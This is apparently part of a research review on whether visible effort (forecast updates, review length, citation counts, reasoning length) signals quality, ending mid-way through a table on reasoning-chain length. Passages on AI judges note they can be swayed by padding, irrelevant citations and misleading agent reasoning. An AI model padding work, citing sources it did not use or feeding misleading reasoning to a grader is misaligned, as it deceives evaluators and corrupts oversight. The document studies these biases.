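The largest study of how forecasters revise their predictions comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a leader's fall from power, and could change them until the question closed. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 400,000 of these forecasts on almost 500 questions. Its main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions.

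They separated three habits that a simple count of activity would combine. Suppose a forecaster starts at 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and finally drops to 9%. The repeated 25% is a confirmation. The update frequency is three, because it counts the first forecast as well as the two changes. Those changes were 20 and 36 percentage points, so the average update size is 28 points.

Atanasov and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who gave that outcome 80% scores 0.08 and one who gave it 50% scores 0.5. The researchers measured each person's habits on half of that person's questions and accuracy on the other half, to avoid explaining scores by behaviour on the same questions. The table gives the predicted score for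 someone one standard deviation below or above average on each habit, with the other two held at their averages.

| Habit | Low value | Brier score | High value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of update | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries that were confirmations | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The most accurate forecasters changed their forecasts often and by small amounts. People who often confirmed their forecasts without changing them logged in more, but their forecasts were slightly worse. The number of questions someone attempted had no relation to accuracy.

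On its own, update frequency had a correlation of 0.32 with accuracy on the other half of the questions, enough to pick the better of two forecasters about 60% of the time. Small updates had a correlation of 0.45, enough to pick the better forecaster 65% of the time. For past accuracy, the figures were 0.75 and 77%, and the effect of update frequency fell by half once the analysis included past accuracy. These figures are far higher than those for analysts, partly because they describe people's average accuracy over dozens of questions, where luck matters less than in a single forecast. They measure how well a habit identifies a good forecaster, rather than how well it identifies the better of two answers to one question.

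#### Does frequent updating raise the score by itself?

The tournament's scoring favoured people who updated their forecasts. It scored every forecaster for each day after their first forecast, carrying old forecasts forward until the person changed them. Suppose two people with identical judgement forecast an event on a question that stays open for 100 days. The evidence supports 60% for the first 50 days and 80% for the rest, and the event happens. One forecaster moves to 80% on day 51, while the other never returns to the question. The first averages 0.20 and the second 0.32, where lower is better, although both would have given the same answer if asked on any day.

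A good part of the link between frequent updating and accuracy seems to arise because people who update often usually make their last forecast later, when more is known. Their first forecasts were no more accurate than other people's, but their last forecasts were more accurate, by 0.18 standard deviations for each standard deviation of updating frequency.

Recency explains only part of frequent updaters' advantage. Atanasov and colleagues also compared individual forecasts, adjusting for how far the question had run and whether it was the person's first, second or later forecast. Frequent updaters' forecasts were still better by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with an improvement of 0.73 from a question's opening to its close. Forecasters could also gain accuracy without insight by lowering an event's probability as its deadline approaches, as long as the event doesn't happen. Most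 of the questions allowed this, but update frequency predicted accuracy about as well on the rest. However, far fewer forecasters had answered enough of those questions to be included.

The fund's eight reports arrive on the same day, so none of them benefits from later news. The closest comparison in the tournament is between first forecasts. How often people updated was no guide to the accuracy of their first forecasts. The size of their later updates was a good guide, because people who started close to the right answer had less to correct. These people also logged in less often than those who made large changes.

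#### What the randomised training adds

Forecasters who choose to make frequent updates differ in other ways from those who don't. They clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares them to Aesop's tortoise, because their first forecasts were not always good but they worked hard and improved. Testing whether updating itself helps would require getting people to update more or less often than they would choose to.

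The project randomly assigned about half its forecasters to an hour of training in using historical base rates, combining sources and revising in response to news. Training improved accuracy by roughly 8–10%. Trained forecasters made updates that were 12% smaller. They also updated 15% more often, although that difference could be chance (p = 0.075). Atanasov and colleagues estimate that smaller updates accounted for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent updates for 17%, although the range for the second estimate includes zero.

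Training was assigned at random, so it caused the improvement in accuracy. The split into 17% and 29% is less certain because nobody assigned forecasters to update more or less often, and training may have improved their judgement in ways that changed both their habits and their scores. A simulation supports this explanation for the size of updates. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with smaller steps, final accuracy worsened by up to 4%. Slightly larger steps would have helped a little. Good forecasters made small changes because their earlier forecasts needed little correction, so telling a poor forecaster to make small changes would preserve their mistakes.

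More frequent updating may also stop helping beyond some point. The average person in the main sample made two forecasts per question, while superforecasters, the top 2% whom the project put into teams, averaged 5.1. Among superforecasters, the effect of update frequency was about a third smaller and no longer statistically clear, but small updates predicted accuracy as well as they did in the main sample.

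### More information and more confidence

Counting sources raises a different problem, because extra information can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a 1965 experiment, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians and students a case history in four instalments and asked the same multiple-choice questions about the patient after each one. Between the first and last instalments, their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, while their accuracy rose from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%.

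Paul Slovic later found much the same with eight experienced horse-race handicappers, who predicted the results of past races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. They were about as accurate with 5 as with 40, but grew steadily more confident. The handicappers had chosen which items to see first, so the later ones were those they considered less useful. Anyone who reads the best sources first will likewise gain less from the later ones.

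In both experiments the researchers controlled how much information people saw, and the same people answered the same questions throughout. Differences in ability or question difficulty therefore cannot explain the results, so the experiments are stronger evidence about cause than a comparison between analysts. If consulting more sources makes an author more confident, a report's long bibliography and confident tone are not two independent reasons to trust its conclusion.

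Knowing more about finance can make forecasts worse. Yates, McDaniel and Brown tried to explain earlier findings that novices sometimes forecast share prices better than people who know more.

Studies of company filings are more encouraging. American companies file their accounts and other disclosures on EDGAR, a public database whose servers record which filings each visitor opens. *Analyst information acquisition via EDGAR* (2021) matched these records to analysts' brokerages. Analysts used the database for 24% of their updates, viewing eight filings on average. Those who used it had significantly smaller errors than their peers, and heavier use was also associated with smaller errors. Their reports contained longer and more informative analysis. Because the records identify brokerages rather than individual analysts, a colleague may have done some of the reading.

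Analysts may have opened more filings for companies they already understood well, so this doesn't settle whether reading them helped. *Informing the Market* offers a better test, based on filings going online in stages between 1993 and 1996. Afterwards, analysts produced more information, and it was more accurate.

The findings on filings are compatible with the older experiments because the value of another source depends on what it contains and whether the reader uses it. A company's accounts contain figures that go directly into next year's earnings, so an analyst who skips them will miss something, but more of a patient's biography may have no bearing on the questions. A count of sources measures neither content nor use. The analysts also read the filings out of their clients' sight, so they had little reason to open one except to learn from it, whereas a report's author can add a citation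 just for the reader to see.

### What reputation and later scoring contribute

The tournament's forecasters gained nothing by appearing busy. They received a gift certificate for forecasting on at least 25 questions, but no money for updating or for accuracy. The public leaderboard and the title of superforecaster depended on Brier scores, and forecasters can expect their best score when they give the probability they believe. Updating could improve their standing only by making their forecasts more accurate. The 0.32 correlation was measured under these conditions, and it might have been much lower if the organisers had paid for each update.

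Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Robert Fildes and others examined experts' adjustments to a statistical model's supply chain forecasts. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, while small ones made them worse. The experts may have made many of the small ones to show that they were paying attention.

Sell-side analysts are a more useful case because they seem to gain from displaying work. Of the quarter who issued the fewest types of forecast, 28% lost their jobs the following year, compared with 13% of the quarter who issued the most. The link remained after Pope and Wang controlled for accuracy, so employers may value a wide range of forecasts for its own sake, or for other qualities that go with it. Even so, analysts who issued more types of forecast were also more accurate. The most likely reason is that forecasts are scored later, so an analyst can't keep adding careless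 numbers for long without somebody noticing.

Ben-Rephael and colleagues found that analysts who worked longer days were no more likely to be named "All-Stars" in a magazine's annual poll, a title associated with 61% higher pay. Analysts who spent more time away from their desks were more likely to win. The difference came from travel unconnected with company events, which probably included meetings with the investors who vote. An analyst's standing among clients is therefore only a partial check on the quality of their research.

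A language model has no job to lose, and nothing happens to it when one of its forecasts turns out wrong. Its developer has a reputation, but a bad estimate of Japan's elderly market in 2050 cannot damage that reputation until decades later, when the model will be long out of use. Developers score a model's work during training and could base those scores on forecasts whose outcomes are now known, which would favour research that makes forecasts more accurate. Work that nobody can check gets no such score, so the model does not face the risk that discourages an analyst from listing unsupported figures. It can fill forty rows of a table with figures for 2050 at no more risk than filling four.

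The fund could bring back a little of that risk by asking each system for forecasts that the fund can check soon, such as next year's spending on home care in Japan. If the fund kept these forecasts and used their accuracy to choose its next supplier, suppliers could lose business by being careless. The results would arrive too late for the present decision, and a system that predicts well one year ahead may still predict poorly twenty-four years ahead.

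## Length and quality of peer review reports

Peer reviews are rarely shown to be right or wrong, unlike an analyst's forecast, which can be checked against a company's accounts within a year or so. Editors nevertheless use these reviews to decide what to publish. If one reviewer finds a paper's main experiment sound and another finds it flawed, the editor can only learn who is right by examining the experiment, which was the reviewers' job. Few editors have time for that, so they look for signs that a reviewer read the paper carefully, such as a long report with numbered comments.

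Peer review is much closer to the pension fund's problem than forecasting is. According to Publons' *Global State Of Peer Review 2018* (2018), researchers have no robust measure of a review's quality and rely on indirect ones, such as its length or the prestige of the journal that requested it. Reviewers have so far had little reason to pad their reviews, since the work is mostly unpaid and few people see it. Length is therefore at least as likely to be a useful proxy for effort here as anywhere else.

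### Longer reviews at more prestigious journals

Publons, a website where researchers record the reviews they write, has data in which the average review is 477 words long. It sorted reviews into twenty groups of about 4,500 by the journal's impact factor, which is roughly the number of citations a recent paper in the journal receives in a year. Reviews were longer for journals with higher impact factors.

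Publons called length an "admittedly weak" indicator and suggested other reasons for the pattern. Reviewers in established research countries such as the United States and Germany averaged 528 words, compared with 250 in emerging ones such as China and Brazil, perhaps because fewer reviewers there are comfortable writing in English. High-impact journals may recruit more reviewers from established countries, and may publish more in fields where reviews tend to be long. Within physics, Physics Today's *physics reviewers are concise* found no obvious relation between impact factor and length.

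The mix of fields can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears within medicine and biology. Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness*, studied 10,000 reports for 1,644 journals in these fields. The median report had 185 words for journals in the lowest tenth by impact factor and 387 for those in the highest. They also trained a language model to classify each sentence by content. Reports for the highest tenth had about 12.5 sentences on a study's methods, against 6.1 for the lowest, while other kinds of comment increased only slightly. The extra length was therefore mostly comments on methods, the part of a review most likely to expose a mistake.

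But lengths varied widely within each group. A quarter of reports for the tenth of journals with the highest impact factors, which includes leading medical journals, had 213 words or fewer, and a quarter of those for the lowest tenth had 359 or more. If lengths are roughly lognormal, a random report for the highest tenth would be longer than a random one for the lowest about 70% of the time. Severin and colleagues concluded that impact factor is a bad predictor of the quality of an individual review.

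Impact factor describes the journal, so it is the same for two reports on the same submission and can't show which is better. A link between impact factor and report length suggests at most that better journals get more thorough reviews on average.

### Longer reviews and later citations

Maddi and Miotti (2024), in *On The Peer Review Reports*, compared the length of one review of each of 57,482 published papers with how often the paper was cited. They expected longer reviews to ask for more changes, which would improve the papers and lead to more citations. Their analysis controlled for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding, international collaboration and whether the paper was free to read.

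A statistical procedure divided the reports into five classes by length. Papers with a report in the two longest classes, 947 words or more, received significantly more citations. Only a tenth of the reports were that long. Among shorter reports, length had no clear link with citations.

The figure of 947 words is less meaningful than it looks, because the procedure set it from the distribution of report lengths, without using the citations. A different way of dividing the reports would have produced a different number. It nevertheless became a standard for reviewers in the headline of Maddi and Miotti's blog post for the London School of Economics, *the best peer review reports are at least 947 words* (2024).

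The study also compares reviews of different papers, so an ambitious paper may attract both a long report and many citations, even if the report does not change the paper. Maddi and Miotti acknowledge this possibility and suggest comparing published papers with their earlier drafts, which would show whether long reports lead to larger changes. Reviewers also chose which reports to record on Publons, and may have left out their careless ones. For 94% of the papers, the site held only one report and did not record whether it came from the first round of review or a later one.

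More fundamentally, citations measure interest in a paper, and an excellent review may not increase that interest. A reviewer who finds a fatal error and stops publication has done a reviewer's most useful work, but the study leaves out that review because it includes only published papers. If a reviewer misses an error in a fashionable paper, the paper's citations still count in the review's favor.

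### A trial with padded reviews

Longer reviews usually have more substance too, so these studies can't show which of the two a reader is responding to. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, separated them in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They chose ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version that added no useful information. They pasted in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary under other headings, turned the form's headings into introductory sentences and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. In one review, the heading "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency", and the criticism below it stayed almost the same. The padding lengthened the reviews from 200–300 words to 600–850.

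The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference, or had overseen their review as meta-reviewers, but had not seen these reviews before. Goldberg and colleagues gave each evaluator a paper and either the original or the padded version of one of its reviews, chosen at random. About 23 people rated each version, and nobody told the evaluators that the experiment was about length.

On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. In pairs of ratings, one for each version of the same review, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half. Meta-reviewers, who handle many papers and might be expected to notice padding, rated the padded versions 0.39 points higher. Evaluators also rated four separate criteria on five-point scales.

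| What evaluators rated | Points on the scale | Gain from padding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 | 0.56 |
| Coverage of the required aspects | 5 | 0.83 |
| Constructive feedback | 5 | 0.37 |
| Support for its judgements | 5 | 0.31 |
| Understanding of the paper | 5 | 0.25 |

Scores for coverage rose most, perhaps because a longer text seems to cover more. Evaluators also credited the padded reviews with a better understanding of the paper, which is more worrying because the padding was only repetition and text copied from the paper.

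The evaluators were volunteers and their ratings had no consequences. An editor who knows the paper well might spot a pasted abstract sooner. As Goldberg and colleagues point out, the trial also does not settle whether reviews that are long for good reasons are better. It does show that a reviewer can get a higher rating by pasting in text. Some reviewers may want higher ratings, since NeurIPS gives awards to its top reviewers, and more than 60% of 30 research funders in a European survey routinely rated every review they received.

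### How far quality ratings can be trusted

Testing whether longer reviews are better requires a separate measure of quality, usually somebody's rating. Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 ordinary reviews from the same conference. Leaving out ties, two people who rated the same two reviews disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Reviewers disagree about papers at a similar rate.

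Their figures also imply that, when the raters are not the paper's authors, only about a third of the variation in ratings reflects agreement about which reviews are better. The rest comes from some raters being more generous than others and from individual reactions to particular reviews.

Disagreement of this kind makes real correlations look weaker. If length had a correlation of 0.3 with the quality that raters agree on, its correlation with one person's ratings would be only about 0.18. Averaging many ratings would largely fix this, but it wouldn't remove the bias towards length that the trial shows raters share.

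A rough calculation suggests that this bias could produce a weak correlation between length and ratings even if length had nothing to do with quality. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that human reviews at ICLR, a similar conference, average 454 words with a standard deviation of 230. If raters give the same extra credit for each doubling of length, at the rate the trial found, a review one standard deviation longer than average would gain about 0.22 points, enough to produce a correlation of about 0.17. A 2012 study at a computer vision conference found a weak positive correlation between length and how helpful authors found their reviews, which bias alone might explain.

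Authors are especially poor judges of the reviews they receive. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. They chose pairs in which the two reviews were similar in length and other people had rated them about equally. In the results they presented at a conference on peer review, authors gave the favourable reviews an average of 4.65 and the unfavourable ones 3.24, a gap two and a half times as large as the effect of padding.

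Ratings do have some value, though. In 1998, Michael Callaham and others sent reviewers an invented manuscript with deliberate flaws, so they could count how many each reviewer found. Editors' ratings of the reviews rose somewhat with that count. Repeating the experiment and counting the words in each review would test length much better than citations or impact factors do, and it would compare reviews of the same paper.

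### Scoring reviews by their text

Some researchers score specific features of the text instead of relying on general impressions. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) used a language model to score 4,334 conference reviews. Length had a correlation of 0.30 with the correctness of a review's claims, 0.16 with how well it supported them and −0.12 with its completeness. Even at 0.30, the longer of two reviews would be the more correct one only about 60% of the time, and the correlations pool reviews of different papers. The scores are preliminary, and the language model may itself be biased towards length. Reviewers' confidence had very low correlations with all three scores, and in an earlier experiment with human raters it had no correlation with quality.

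*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak et al., 2026) uses the plain average of six measures to test whether reviews at AI conferences had become worse. Two measure the amount of content by counting characters and separate points, two assess whether authors can act on the comments, and two assess whether the comments refer to specific parts of the paper. The study found no consistent decline across roughly 1,000 reviews from almost every conference and year it covered between 2018 and 2025.

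The score correlated at 0.6 with one set of human ratings and at between 0.5 and 0.8 with those of three expert raters. Length is only one of its six parts, so these figures don't show how well length alone would predict the ratings. The human ratings are also unreliable. When Kuznetsov and colleagues applied another team's rating instructions, their experts agreed moderately about overall quality but no better than chance about whether a review was factually accurate.

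Longer reviews usually made more points, but length and the number of points didn't always change together over time. The median ICLR review was roughly 400–900 characters longer in 2025 than in 2018, yet it made about the same number of separate points. It did contain more explicit requests to the authors, so the extra text wasn't all padding. At NeurIPS, length hardly changed between 2021 and 2025, while the number of points fell by one to three. Both conferences changed their review forms during these years, which may explain some of this. Still, tracking only length would have suggested an improvement at ICLR that the count of points doesn't confirm, and would have missed a decline at NeurIPS.

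### Screening out negligent reviews

Length is a more plausible guide to quality among very short reviews. A reviewer can't explain three problems with an experiment in twenty words, though a long review may also contain little substance. The lowest-scoring review that Kuznetsov and colleagues found gave the paper a marginally favourable rating and consisted of the words "I will add it tomorrow", but the reviewer never added anything. A minimum word count would have caught this review. *Being critical and constructive*, a guide for librarians who review papers, advises that longer reviews are generally better than very brief ones. It cites mixed evidence on hours of work. One study linked spending four hours or more with better reviews, while another found that quality stopped improving after three.

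A strict minimum would also catch some honest reviewers. When Kuznetsov and colleagues read the lowest-scoring 1% of reviews, they found placeholder text, but also reviewers who had declined for lack of expertise and others who had flagged a paper for immediate rejection. Most of the reviews were genuine attempts. One sentence that points out that a proof assumes its own conclusion can be more useful than two pages on presentation. An editor would therefore do better to ask the reviewer for more than to discard a very short review.

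None of these studies measured how many negligent reviews a minimum length would catch, or how many good ones it would reject. The citation data don't help, since papers whose report had fewer than 232 words were not clearly cited less than papers whose report had several hundred. The shorter group includes both twenty-word reports and much fuller ones, and some of its papers may have needed few changes. The main argument for a minimum is that a very short review can't contain much.

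A minimum length also works only against people who don't try to get past it. Pasting an abstract into a form takes a few seconds, and reviews written with AI, which are much longer than human ones, would pass easily.

The evidence is much weaker for ranking reviews that are already adequate. The positive correlations are small, they come from comparisons across different papers, and raters' bias towards length could produce correlations of similar size. The fund could therefore reasonably send back a two-paragraph report on Japan's elderly market and ask for more, but it would have little reason to prefer a sixty-page report to a thirty-page one.

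## Whether readers and AI judges favour visible effort

Evaluators at NeurIPS gave reviews higher ratings when they were padded with text that added nothing. If raters generally do this, the bias distorts much of the evidence on AI systems, because studies of open-ended work usually measure quality by votes from people or verdicts from AI judges. Researchers can test for this bias by varying how much effort a piece of work appears to have taken without changing the work itself.

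### The same work with different stated hours

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) ran the best-known tests of whether people favour work that they think took longer. In the first experiment, people judged a poem after hearing that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those who heard 18 rated the poem more highly and thought a magazine would pay more for it. In the second, participants compared two paintings by one artist. Half heard that the first painting had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described art experts relied on the hours no less than novices did. Kruger and colleagues called this habit the effort heuristic.

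Their third experiment is the most relevant to work that cannot be checked. Participants rated a piece of medieval armour that a blacksmith had supposedly made in either 15 or 110 hours. The stated hours influenced their ratings more when the picture was in low resolution, which made the armour itself harder to judge.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) found the effect again for the paintings but not for the poem, and a revised version of the poem experiment was inconclusive. FORRT's replication database entry, *The effort heuristic*, lists no other attempt, so the finding about the low-resolution picture still comes only from the original experiment.

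The heuristic also depends on what people believe about the work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and this affected whether they inferred quality from effort. Someone buying a research report probably thinks research takes effort, but none of these experiments used research reports.

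### Showing the work as it happens

In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Buell and Norton studied automated services, which are more like an AI research system than a poet is. They asked 266 people to search for flights on a simulated travel website that gave everyone the same itineraries and prices. During the wait, some people saw only a progress bar, while others also saw which sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding. People who saw the work rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, and those who saw only the bar rated it at 4.96.

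In a second experiment, 118 people tried two rival sites with identical results, one instant and one slow. When the slow site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute. So people preferred the slow site because it displayed its work, not because it was slow.

It is less clear whether they cared how much work the display showed. In another experiment the site searched either 3 or 36 sources and found the same best fare either way. The number of sources had no statistically significant effect on perceived value, but there were only 116 participants, and those who saw the work gave average ratings of 5.16 for 36 sources and 4.65 for 3. Buell and Norton's analysis also suggests that people felt grateful to a service that seemed to be working for them, and that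 this gratitude raised their ratings. That could happen even if they did not believe the results were more accurate.

Similar effects appear with chatbots. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that began answering after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delays were artificial and unrelated to the quality of the answers, but people in the 2-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Participants often interpreted the longer delays as a sign of deliberation.

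In *Worth the Wait*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found a much larger effect in ordinary use. They studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Visitors normally watch each answer appear as the model writes it. From March 2026, the site saved money by sometimes reusing an answer the same model had already given to the same question, choosing at random when to do so. A reused answer typically appeared in full in 0.3 seconds.

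In votes that picked a winner, reused answers were 25.8 percentage points less likely to win than fresh answers to the same question. The 265 texts that had such votes in both forms won 57% of the time when visitors watched them appear gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant version superficial or incorrect more often.

These voters were not judging the text alone, but effort may not be the reason. Text that appears gradually may be easier to follow, and Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Many of the questions were trivial, such as asking for the capital of France. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took longer did no better. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues' result, because compar:IA shows neither answer until both models have started, so voters can't see which took longer to begin.

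### Length and citations in Search Arena

The pension fund will see how long each report is and how many sources it cites, but not stated hours or animations. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, tested length and number of sources on a large public website. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations in which two anonymous models with web search answered the same person, and 12,652 votes on which model did better, each a within-task comparison.

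They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. They then added the difference between the two answers on a feature such as length:

log odds that A beats B = (*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>) + *β*(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *s* is a system's strength, *x* is the feature and *β* is the coefficient estimated from the votes. If *β* is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than the two systems' strengths would predict. Miroyan and colleagues put the differences on a normalised scale. The last column converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit ahead on that scale beats an otherwise evenly matched one.

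| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 57% |

The last two coefficients imply that irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra voter support as citations that backed up the claim. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters who opened the sources would presumably have marked answers down for both kinds of bad citation, so many voters were probably responding to the presence of citations without checking them.

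Miroyan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational. The counts of supporting and irrelevant citations both rise with the number of claims an answer makes, so voters may partly have been rewarding fuller answers. A language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, and it did so for only about 800 conversations. If it often confused supporting citations with irrelevant ones, the two coefficients would be similar even if voters could tell the difference. For some of the irrelevant citations, the claim departed only slightly from the source.

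The preference for length was weaker when people wanted a single fact, with a coefficient of 0.156, less than half the overall figure. Ranking answers by their number of sources would also have penalised some useful work. Models that reasoned before answering generally won more votes, yet they cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages.

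Specialists seem less impressed by citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen when its lead in number of citations was one standard deviation larger, and 1.8 points more likely when its lead in source diversity was one standard deviation larger. Length had no significant effect.

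These results conflict with Search Arena less than they seem to. Hou and colleagues held diversity constant when they estimated the effect of the count, so a higher count largely meant citing the same sources again. Their researchers also had access to the cited sources, and both systems started from the same set of retrieved documents. The count is therefore a poor measure of how widely a system had searched, which is what the fund hopes to learn from it.

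### Preferred answers and accurate ones

Favouring long, well-referenced answers would do little harm if those answers were also the most accurate. In 2026, Arena, the company that runs Search Arena and a similar site for general chat, published a ranking that can be used to check whether they are. It extracted more than 2 million claims from answers on the two sites, keeping only those that someone could check on the web. AI search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena adjusted these estimates using a set of verified examples. An answer's factuality score is the average probability for its claims.

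Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and human preference, and described the two as "largely orthogonal". Most of the models people liked best dropped in the ranking as factuality received more weight. On Search Arena, answers averaged nearly ten checkable claims and 89% of claims were true, so a typical answer contained about one false claim. Voters would have had to find that claim among the others, often on a subject they knew little about.

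The weak correlation shows that popularity with voters is a poor substitute for checking facts, but it doesn't mean that voters are mostly wrong. Arena's measure ignores whether an answer is useful, and a model that says nothing informative makes no false claims. Voters may reasonably prefer a helpful answer with one small error. The correlation also compares models rather than answers to the same question, so the fund can't use it to estimate how often the preferred report of eight would be the most accurate.

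### Length and citation bias in AI judges

AI judges had a reputation for favouring long answers, but newer results are mixed on whether they still do. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on a standard set of 2,391 comparisons. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011.

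That result differs strikingly from the strong bias that researchers reported in 2023, but it comes from one set of comparisons and one set of judging instructions. The comparisons also used ordinary answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so a judge that gave undeserved credit for length could still show no correlation if the longer answers happened to be slightly worse.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports less reassuring results from tests of five AI judges on pairs of answers built to differ mainly in filler. Three judges clearly preferred the padded version, scoring between 0.24 and 0.44 on an index where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. A simple length penalty would therefore correct some judges but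 make others worse, and it would take credit away from longer answers that deserve it.

Judges also differ over citations. Hou and colleagues had four AI judges repeat their researchers' comparisons without being able to open the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had. One, a model trained specifically to grade answers, was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when its lead in number of citations was one standard deviation larger. The number of citations made no significant difference to two of the others, but both strongly preferred longer answers.

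Telling a judge to ignore length seems to achieve little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of verdicts stayed the same. *Judging the Judges* covers several other corrections, of which asking the judge to reason step by step worked best for three of the models on a set of deliberately misleading answers. Showing each pair in both orders, a common remedy for favouring whichever answer comes first, made three models less accurate on the same set, by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 biases, including length and appeals to authority, and found that even strong judges remained highly susceptible to several of them. It proposes training judges to resist bias. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), judges marked more failed runs as successes when they read misleading reasoning, although the agents' actions had not changed.

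Measuring a judge's consistency doesn't detect any of this. One small model in Norman and colleagues' study almost always repeated its own verdicts, yet it chose the answer in the same position 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would have done so half the time. Accuracy on checkable work is only a little more informative. The best judges picked the correct answer about 96% of the time on a set that included maths and coding problems, but a strong model can solve many such problems itself. It can't work out the size of Japan's elderly market in 2050, so it has to rely more on how a report on that subject looks.

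### Testing a proxy against biased ratings

Raters' preference for length could by itself explain the weak correlations found in peer review. The same bias can also make visible effort seem to indicate higher quality when it indicates lower quality. In an invented example, a rating equals 0.5 times the report's quality plus 0.4 times its visible effort plus random noise, all in standard deviations. Effort and quality have a correlation of −0.2, so reports that show more effort tend to be slightly worse. The correlation between effort and the ratings is then 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.4 = 0.3. Researchers using these ratings would conclude that effort is a useful proxy for quality, and a fund that followed their conclusion would pick whichever of its eight reports showed the most effort. On average, that report's rating would be 0.43 standard deviations above that of a randomly chosen report, but its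 quality would be 0.28 standard deviations lower.

Averaging many ratings removes only the noise, so it would raise the correlation in the example from 0.3 to 0.52 and make the wrong conclusion look better supported. Checking an AI judge against human voters won't reveal the bias if both favour length, and training a model on their ratings would reward longer answers.

Researchers could measure the bias with an experiment like the padded-review trial and then subtract it. But the correction may not work for other raters, since the five judges in *Judging the Judges* were not all biased in the same direction.

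## Reasoning length and correct answers in language models

Most research on reasoning length uses competition maths or multiple-choice science questions and marks the answers against a key, so raters' preference for length can't distort the results. The results still look contradictory. In some experiments models are more accurate when they reason for longer, but in others the longer answers are more often wrong.

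Much of the contradiction comes from a difference in study design. Some researchers compare a model's short and long attempts at the same question without setting the length. Others set the amount of reasoning, for example by choosing a higher effort setting. Comparing repeated attempts is closer to the pension fund's choice between finished reports, while experiments that set the amount would help the fund decide how much reasoning to pay for.

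### Several attempts at the same question

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues had four open models answer each question 20 times, then compared the attempt with the shortest reasoning, the one with the longest and a random one. The questions came from three maths competitions with 30 problems each and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

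| Model | Maths, shortest | Maths, random | Maths, longest | Science, shortest | Science, random | Science, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 57.6 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 63.7 | 54.5 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 63.1 |

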